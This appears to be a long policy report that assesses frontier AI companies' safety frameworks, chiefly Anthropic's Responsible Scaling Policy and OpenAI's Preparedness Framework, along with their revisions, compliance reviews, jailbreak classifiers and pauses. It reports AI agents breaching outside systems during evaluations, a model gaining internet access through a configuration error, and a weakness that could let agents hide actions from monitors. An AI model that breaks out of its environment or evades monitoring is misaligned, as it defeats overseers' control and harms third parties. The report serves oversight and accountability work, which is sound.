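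xAI's release of Grok 4 is the closest of these cases to a direct test of a framework, because Stelling and colleagues' charge concerns the thresholds in the company's own draft. xAI could answer that a draft is not yet company policy. That would clear it of breaking a rule, but it would also mean that the document it had published to meet the Seoul deadline committed it to nothing. The Future of Life Institute later found the same weakness in xAI's framework, which has no procedure for letting a breached threshold affect a decision to release a model. One expert called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The institute's 2026 survey asked about frameworks and safety practices, so by not answering it xAI passed up a chance to explain how it makes such decisions.

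A 2026 dispute concerns the internal use of models before public release. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Future of Life Institute objected that this left the risks of internal use largely unassessed and urged OpenAI to evaluate them before such use. Whether OpenAI broke its promise to assess models before deployment depends on whether staff use counts as deployment and on what its own tests had already covered. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to internal use, so its competitors may be doing the same or worse.

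Anthropic's work for the US military led to another dispute in 2026. The company's limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance are separate from its RSP, but they raise the same problem of verification. According to the institute, journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about its possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The institute's experts criticised the company's "questionable military engagements". Amodei may be right about the rule, but a company that doesn't know how a customer used its model can't itself confirm that the customer stayed within the limits.

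### Third-party compliance reviews

An independent reviewer with access to a company's files and staff could answer many of the questions that model cards leave open. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a review might work. The reviewer would check whether the company was following its framework, but not whether the framework was good enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

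The candidates include large accounting firms, law firms, consultancies, security auditors and organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. An accounting firm would know how to run an audit but might struggle to judge a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, so the researchers suggest pairing it with specialists. METR has the technical knowledge, but it would sometimes review commitments it had helped companies write. At least one of the paper's 14 authors also comes from METR.

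The reviewer's findings would depend on what the company let them see. Organisation charts and published policies describe how a company intends to govern itself. Internal reports describe its procedures, and interviews can reveal whether staff follow them. A reviewer might also need access to code and monitoring systems to check whether a safeguard is running.

Homewood and colleagues set out three levels of ambition.

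| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and a model-testing organisation | Accounting firm and experts in each risk |
| Evidence | Policies and organisation charts | Internal procedures and staff interviews as well | Operational and technical evidence as well |
| Method | Compare conduct with the framework as written | Turn the framework into a short list of controls and check each one | Use a full list of controls |
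| Told to the public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company isn't complying | No delay to its plans | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in all key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Turning a framework into a list of controls would help with vague wording. If a framework promises "regular" tests, the company and the reviewer would have to agree how often to test before anyone could say whether the company had kept its promise.

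The researchers expect reviews to improve adherence as well as measure it. They cite evidence that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that some tell auditors about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. Other employees may withhold information from reviewers, and wrongly passing a company could make everyone less careful.

The paper doesn't estimate what a review would cost. Fees would rise with the hours worked, and the company's managers, lawyers and interviewed staff would also have to spend time on the review. Some of the fees and staff time would be much the same for a review of any size, so they would burden small developers most.

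Outside reviews also create a security risk, since a reviewer who learns how a company protects its models could leak or misuse that knowledge. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, they write, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and letting them read the most sensitive documents only on site. Banks and cloud providers already accept outside security reviews on similar terms.

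By May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission compliance reviews. OpenAI had promised outside audits of its security controls, which are only one part of its framework. Anthropic also held a certificate for ISO 27001, an international information security standard, but it doesn't cover whether the company tests its models when its RSP requires it to.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still credited Anthropic with a commitment to third-party compliance reviews. But one of its experts, considering the company's safety testing, found "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The experts also found no formal audit at Google DeepMind and no audit body at xAI. A funder who wants to count Anthropic's or G42's promise as kept should ask who carried out the review, which parts of the framework it covered and what it found. Confirmation that a review took place would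 satisfy the minimalist standard but wouldn't show whether the company had passed.

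## What the frameworks changed inside companies

An evaluator can credit a framework with a result only by finding a safeguard, delay or restriction that the company would otherwise have skipped or postponed. The best-documented candidate is Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, about 20 months after the company first described them.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

By 2025 Anthropic had reworded the ASL-3 threshold to cover models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below this threshold to need only the ordinary protections, but it had improved on some tests that stand in for biological weapons work. After that model's release,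 Anthropic decided to put ASL-3 safeguards on its next most advanced model, even if it hadn't yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready early, and it expected to find faults in them.

The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it performed differently from any model they had tried before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, improved more modestly and did not come close to the threshold, so Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to it.

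Anthropic called its decision to apply the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 a precaution. But its policy, as Anthropic described it at the time, also required those safeguards for any model the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and it had not determined that for Opus 4. The policy may therefore have required what the company presented as voluntary. If so, the wording of the rule mattered a great deal, because it put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to release the model with weaker safeguards.

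The main safeguard against misuse was a set of language models, called Constitutional Classifiers, that check users' requests and the main model's answers in real time and block dangerous ones. To build them, Anthropic classed uses of its models as forbidden, clearly acceptable, or possibly acceptable but relevant to weapons. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

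Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences. Experts had told the company that making weapons such as nerve agents takes a long time and often fails, so an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly. The classifiers were not meant to hide individual public facts, such as a nerve agent's chemical formula.

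Before the launch, Anthropic paid outside hackers to try to beat the classifiers. They and other testers found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic says it found effective fixes. It planned to respond to later jailbreaks within days or weeks by generating many variants of a successful attack and training a classifier to recognise them. It also let vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

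### Whether the policy caused them

Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the RSP. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure for them.

Karnofsky puts even more weight on cooperation between departments. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap to run and update them as those systems changed. Other staff handled complaints about blocked requests and ruled on exemptions. Someone also had to ensure that companies selling access to Claude on their own platforms ran the same filters. The people involved had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous. The RSP had made resistance to jailbreaks a declared company goal, so Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the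 policy, took part in decisions that could affect that goal and met regularly with the departments. He thinks that without such a goal, only some people would have worked on the problem and the defences would have been weak.

Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says gathering the information showed the company its weakest points. Since then, when staff have proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

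Karnofsky is not neutral, since he helped develop the idea behind the policy and advised the Responsible Scaling Officer on how to meet the ASL-3 requirements. Anthropic agrees with him, but it is judging its own policy. Still, the mechanism he describes is specific and plausible. A safeguard that needs work from many departments can easily fail if none of them is responsible for it. He also says he is quite unsure whether the result was worth the effort, which he would have had little reason to admit if he only wanted to praise the policy.

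Budgets and staffing plans from before and after the RSP would be better evidence, as would a comparison with a company that had equally capable models but no framework. OpenAI doesn't provide that comparison, because it activated its safeguards against biological misuse, two months after Anthropic, under a framework of its own. Both frameworks may have led to the safeguards, or any large AI company may have wanted them once its models could plausibly help with a biological weapon, if only to avoid blame for an attack.

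### The mixed result on security

ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect its model weights better against theft. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Many of these controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights, followed the practice of other careful organisations.

A less common control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A thief sending out 10 megabytes a second needs about 28 hours to steal them. At 1 megabyte a second, the theft takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary, but said it had already learned more about how data left its systems by setting them.

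Karnofsky thinks the RSP led Anthropic to expand its security staff and resources faster, which he considers good, and that the limits on outgoing data were a reasonable bet. He is less sure that the company should have emphasized model weights so heavily, an emphasis he had promoted himself. It may have neglected the many small, unglamorous improvements that each protect against several kinds of attack.

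Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed it required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. If they were right, Anthropic probably fell short of its own standard. Others thought it didn't cover such insiders, and he thinks Anthropic probably meets that lower standard even without its limits on outgoing data. Those limits, its most distinctive security measure, would then have gone beyond what the policy required. The RSP clearly led people to work on security, but it is much harder to tell whether that work was what the policy called for.

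### Tests that could not settle the matter

Anthropic's experience with biology also exposed a problem with thresholds themselves. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't show that the risk is low, but it can't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could really help a novice make a weapon. Suppose also that a model that could do so would pass the quick tests 95% of the time, and one that couldn't would pass 80% of the time. If the model passes, the evaluator's estimate rises only to 23%. If it fails, the estimate drops to 6%.

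More realistic studies, such as the laboratory trial Anthropic supported, take so long that the company has more powerful models by the time the studies end. The trial's results were ambiguous, but even if they had been clear, people would have argued about whether they applied to the newer models.

This uncertainty didn't stop Anthropic from applying the safeguards itself as a precaution. But it made for a weak case that competitors or governments should act, and getting them to act was one of the advocates' three goals. Karnofsky still sees some success, because as models improved on the tests, companies acknowledged greater risks and spent more on safeguards when they could have written harder tests instead.

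### Pressure not to declare a threshold crossed

The ASL-3 filters used a moderate amount of extra computing power and drew some complaints from customers. Meeting the requirements of the higher levels would have been a much greater burden. Anthropic had never defined those levels in detail, but people generally understood them to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found the highest level of such security is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models reaching these thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

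He says this target motivated people less than ASL-3 had. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or they could improve security step by step and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He concludes that a public goal motivates a company most when it is ambitious but achievable.

The prospect of a pause also affected how Anthropic assessed risk. If it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its old policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone, which could have been extremely damaging. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Outsiders can't easily check this, because honest people under pressure can settle on the more convenient reading of ambiguous test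 results.

Anthropic responded by removing the commitment to pause. It could instead have kept that commitment and let an independent reviewer decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky supports outside review but considers it experimental, and he says the staff's social ties and likely donations to AI safety groups make impartial reviewers hard to find.

### OpenAI's High and Critical designations

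OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels that call for stronger precautions, High and Critical. A model rated High in biology and chemistry needs stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against acting on its own in harmful ways before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. Critical models need safeguards while still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

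OpenAI gave its first High designation in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks for its user. The designation was for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm but, like Anthropic, it acted as a precaution. It did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to that model's system card.

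The designation changed OpenAI's argument for releasing its models. Three months earlier, the company had written that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. Its argument for releasing ChatGPT agent depended on its safeguards working. OpenAI had begun describing its preparations in June. It announced the designation at launch, so there is no sign that it delayed the product.

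In February 2026 OpenAI released its first model designated High in cybersecurity. The effects of that designation are less well documented, but Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026), a secondhand account, links it to a trial of "trusted access" for cybersecurity work. Such a scheme would change who can use a model's most dangerous abilities while leaving the model on general sale. OpenAI says it has strengthened its defences against cyber misuse with every launch since the February release.

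The Critical designation changed much more. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Twenty-five days after the announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, the company's first at this level.

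OpenAI settled the matter so quickly partly because cyberattacks are easier to test than biological weapons. Testers can give a model real software and see whether it breaks in. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also built an attack that could run commands on a person's computer when their browser opened a malicious page.

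OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then open it to more people working on defence. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Automatic monitors can pause or stop a task that looks unauthorised, and OpenAI expected them to interrupt some harmless work.

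The announcement also shows why OpenAI may have felt less pressure than Anthropic to avoid declaring a threshold crossed. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release in the same document, so by then the label no longer threatened the release. OpenAI still deserves some credit for disclosing its first doubts within a day, when it had weeks of work left to do.

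Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### The pauses of 2026

Several pauses in 2026 would show that frameworks can stop a company if rules written beforehand required them, but not if the companies were reacting to something that had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI's framework already required it to review its safeguards if it found reasonable evidence that they weren't working, but this rule did not mention a pause.

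| What the company stopped | What prompted it | What its framework already required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, from July | The Hugging Face breach | A review of safeguards |
| OpenAI: two weeks of training for models intended for release, announced in August | Mainly the Hugging Face breach | A review of safeguards |
| OpenAI: Astra work that fell short of new security requirements, from 7 August | Tests of Astra | A halt at Critical until OpenAI had set a standard for that level |
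| OpenAI: its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The breach and the tests of Astra | Extra safeguards for models likely to reach Critical |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, for 11 days from September | A model gained limited internet access | A review of safeguards |
| Anthropic: some training | Probably breaches during its own tests | No pause, since the February revision |
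| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety standards not yet met | Adequate safeguards before release |

OpenAI's halt on some Astra work is the best evidence that a framework slowed a company down. In 2023, OpenAI set its first limit on developing dangerous models. The 2025 version of its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards and security needed at that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

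OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. It could reasonably argue either that on 7 August it had not confirmed that Astra was Critical, or that the new requirements were the missing standard, so any work that met them could go ahead. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached this level, and it was still rewriting the framework eleven days after its first finding on Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that already has a model it wants to release has an obvious reason to set a standard it can meet.

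Even so, the finding had effects that the Hugging Face breach doesn't explain. Astra was not involved in the breach. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now monitored all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools because it had decided that the model might be Critical under its framework. It estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covered.

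They are also a small counterexample to Karnofsky's February prediction. He did not believe any frontier company would pause or significantly slow development on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI slowed down for weeks and reported great cost and delays to its research, though much of that came from its response to the breach. It is debatable whether the part due to the framework was significant, since OpenAI was ready to release Astra within a month.

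The two-week pause is weaker evidence. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the breach and the Astra tests as reasons for slowing down, and told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. In September it linked the pause to the breach alone and said it had paused to secure its training systems.

The breach also showed that OpenAI had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest, but the agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A framework that relies on tests to find dangerous models has to make those tests safe, and OpenAI tightened its protections for them only after the breach.

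In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research systems during the pause that followed, and fixed the weaknesses they found. It restarted training on 1 October. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

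OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The incidents prompted this change, which may be the year's largest lasting one in how the company trains models. The framework may still have helped, because a company that already has risk levels, safety staff and an advisory committee can probably respond faster. But nobody has shown how OpenAI would have responded without them.

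Anthropic's pause of some training is harder to credit to a framework. Axios reported that the company had found its models had breached real systems during evaluations, which gave it much the same reason to stop as OpenAI. By then it had also dropped its promise to pause. Its case shows that a company may stop for a while without having promised to, at least when it has an incident to deal with, but offers little evidence about whether a company would accept a long pause because of a test result alone.

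GPT-6.1 Astra falls in between. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites it as an example of a model the company held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Some of those standards were new. OpenAI had introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and now required stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaved as intended.

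But the 2025 framework already required adequate safeguards before the release of any model rated High or above, including safeguards against the model causing harm on its own. If GPT-6.1 Astra was about as good at cyberattacks as its predecessor, OpenAI could release it under that rule only if OpenAI itself judged those safeguards sufficient. The company had tightened its requirements after the breach, so it might have judged the same model ready for release a year earlier.

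## How the commitments were later revised

OpenAI tightened its requirements after the Hugging Face breach, but other revisions have loosened a framework, or tightened one part while loosening another. Anthropic alone has put nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) into effect since 2023. An evaluator learns very little from a company's announcement that it has "updated" its framework until someone compares the old and new clauses.

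### How to code a revision

The evaluator compares the old clause with the new one and lists the situations in which the company would have had to act under the old wording. The change is coded as stricter if the company must now do more or act in more situations, and as looser if it must do less or act in fewer. Separate codes apply if the company moved the duty to another document, which could be easier to change, or made it conditional on what competitors do. One clause can receive several codes.

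Version 2.2 of the RSP, which took effect on 14 May 2025, loosened Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard. The standard had covered all insiders except the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. The old standard would have covered an engineer who planned to steal the model weights and sell them, and the new one would not. Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that a biological attack becomes more likely when many people have access to a model without safeguards, that a jailbreak could give them this access more easily than a theft, and that few employees could carry out a theft anyway.

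Those reasons may be sound, but the evaluator should also record that Anthropic narrowed the standard in this revision only eight days before it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, when the old clause would have applied.

Companies' summaries of their revisions can omit the commitments they dropped. On its web page about version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic announced a new promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It disclosed only in the policy's changelog that this replaced a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one.

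### The promise to pause

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could build more powerful models faster than it could meet its own safety requirements. The commitment remained in version 2.2, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which opens by calling the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

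*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces the broadening of the escape clause to the policy's second version, from October 2024. The first version had allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. The second allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also invest significantly in pressing the US government to act.

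Sixteen months before version 3.0, Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional on competitors' actions. It put the exception in a footnote and left it out of the changelog, which lists the changes the company considered most notable. Someone who read only the changelog would have thought the promise was as firm as before.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay in two situations, which version 3.4, the latest on METR's list, sets out in full:

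- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

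Neither promise applies if one rival at the frontier is careless. Suppose three companies have highly capable models. Anthropic and one competitor have planned excellent safeguards that aren't ready, and the third company has no such plans. Anthropic can continue because it isn't ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. This is close to the situation Anthropic's leaders say they expect.

Anthropic also reserves the term "highly capable" for models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model that could replace the world's leading weapons specialists would not trigger either promise unless it also crossed that threshold. The burden of proof has also shifted. Under version 2.2, Anthropic needed a good case that a model was safely below a threshold before it could use weaker safeguards. It now has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and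 it concedes that it will often lack that information.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company grades its own progress and describes the goals as targets, not hard commitments. It also says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't reach them.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and they cover more than the system cards it releases with each model. In them, Anthropic must assess the overall risk and explain why it believes the benefits justify continuing. The reports also cover some models that only its own staff use. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve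 the report.

Anthropic must commission an external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that outside researchers couldn't judge its conclusions. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. They see a nearly unredacted report and may publish what they like, except confidential information.

The table applies the method to the main changes, mostly as Williams and Freund describe them.

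| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, with an exception for careless rivals | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are careful | Looser, conditional on competitors |
| Security against state-backed theft | Required at a higher level that Anthropic never fully defined | Recommended for the industry | Looser, conditional on competitors |
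| ASL-3 protections | Required, but within reach of the escape clause | Kept regardless of competitors | Slightly stricter |
| AI research | A case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | One higher threshold, with such a case only recommended | Looser |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed | Looser |
| Cyberattacks | Under assessment, without a threshold | Removed | Looser |
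| Sabotage by AI models | No separate category | A category with reporting duties | Stricter |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards in the policy | Specific, non-binding goals in the Roadmap | Moved |
| Risk reporting | Reports tied to particular models | Regular reports on overall risk, including some internal models | Stricter |
| Better safeguards at a competitor | No duty | A significant effort to match them at similar cost | Stricter |

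Comparing the number of stricter and looser duties would be misleading, because most of the stricter ones concern what Anthropic tells people and most of the looser ones concern what it must do before it builds or releases a dangerous model. A funder that cares about transparency could reasonably call version 3.0 an improvement, but one whose money went toward a stopping rule has lost most of what it paid for.

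Anthropic's removal of cyberattacks from its safety framework looks worse in light of later events. Williams and Freund guessed that the company no longer thought cyberattacks were likely to cause a catastrophe. Five months later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and in September OpenAI designated a model as Critical for cyberattacks.

The Roadmap has a better early record, although Anthropic keeps that record itself. By April 2026 the company had met two goals, one of which was to launch several ambitious security research projects. It replaced that goal with more detailed ones, which was sensible, since launching a project is much easier than finishing it. A more demanding goal was to find ways past its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier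 Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, based on a comparison with bounties run from April to September. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of success, so this is some evidence that a non-binding public goal can still lead a company to do difficult work.

### Later versions and the delay of November 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In version 3.1, it stated more clearly that it could pause in situations its promises didn't cover. In version 3.2, it tightened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must now disclose that it has removed material from a public Risk Report, but it no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200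 employees.

The most important later changes concern the threshold for automating AI research, because the promises to delay depend on it. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI improves. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the second, which is harder to reach. In its example, progress normally makes training nine times as effective each year, so twice the rate would make it 81 times as effective.

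Version 3.4 settled another ambiguity in much the same direction. Suppose progress used to be a ninefold gain a year, would have slowed to threefold without AI's help, and is back to ninefold with AI tools. AI has doubled the pace, since two years of threefold gains make ninefold, but progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, arguing that it should mark the start of runaway improvement and that progress in this case might continue at a steady rate. An evaluator can accept that argument and still classify the change as looser than one plausible reading of the old text.

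Anthropic may since have crossed even this threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company activated part of its RSP just before its stock market debut in November. It also relays a claim by CASRAI, a research administration organisation, that Anthropic changed "may imminently meet" to "has met" for its threshold on accelerated AI development in its filing with the US securities regulator. Techkoll is a Swedish site that publishes articles written by AI and reviewed by an editor, so an evaluator should check the filing itself. If the claim is right, Anthropic reached the threshold within nine months of dropping its general promise to pause.

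On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It had also moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei said no particular safety or security problem had prompted the training delay.

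These practices are stricter, but Anthropic is not necessarily obliged to continue them. It can end a voluntary delay without amending its policy, and Amodei did not present this one as an RSP requirement. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wanted the industry to slow down. The 14-day wait is the easiest of the new measures to turn into a rule because it has a fixed length and a clear starting point.

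### Anthropic's earlier revisions

Version 3.0 was the largest revision, but Anthropic had been moving away from precise rules since version 2.0 in October 2024. That version extended the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also dropped the required sixfold safety margin between the warning tests and the dangerous level, because Anthropic couldn't estimate the margin reliably. Early signs of self-replication now led only to further testing and faster preparation, instead of automatically triggering ASL-3 safeguards.

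Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed at most a minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.

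Three days matter little, and Anthropic reasonably argued that less frequent tests could be more thorough. But the longer interval and the end of the sixfold requirement also made the policy easier to follow. An evaluator who measured adherence before and after version 2.0 might find that it had improved because the requirements were looser.

Some early changes made the commitments stricter. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework introduced a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research, and version 2.1 added one for models that could help state programmes develop weapons. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully replace an entry-level researcher, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out. Two weeks later it dropped the AI research threshold. It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much like the one that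 crossing the threshold would have required, so it seems to have been willing to do at least this part of the work.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

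This makes OpenAI's duties conditional on competitors, but the clause is harder to use than Anthropic's 2024 clause because OpenAI has to wait for a rival's release, while Anthropic could act when a rival was about to pass a threshold. Like METR's 2023 escape clause, OpenAI's requires a public admission, but the company has to admit only that it has changed its requirements, not that its own work is unsafe.

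The same revision removed persuasion, one of OpenAI's four original risk categories, from the framework. OpenAI now handles it through the Model Spec, its document on how models should behave, and through limits on using its products for political campaigns. Those rules may prevent some of the same harm, but the framework no longer requires OpenAI to check a model against a capability threshold for persuasion before release.

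Google DeepMind instead tightened its framework five months later, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Its February 2025 revision had been more mixed, turning some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. When Anthropic similarly separated its own commitments from industry recommendations a year later, at least one competitor had already done so.

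xAI's revisions are harder to code. Its final framework was more complete than its draft, but in 2026 it replaced two numerical limits with a general judgement about acceptable risk. That is looser in one practical sense, because outsiders now have less to check.

OpenAI's changes after the summer of 2026, including wider monitoring and the new safety cases, made its safety practices stricter. An evaluator should find out which of these changes OpenAI has written into its framework, because the company could drop the others without a formal revision.

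Williams and Freund had worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By December 2026 the largest competitor had instead added safeguards, although incidents had pushed it to do so. xAI's commitments did become vaguer, but the company was also adapting its framework to new laws, and no direct evidence links this change to Anthropic's.

### The argument over version 3.0

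Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development, and the careful company will lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky added that requirements the company could not meet put pressure on its risk assessments.

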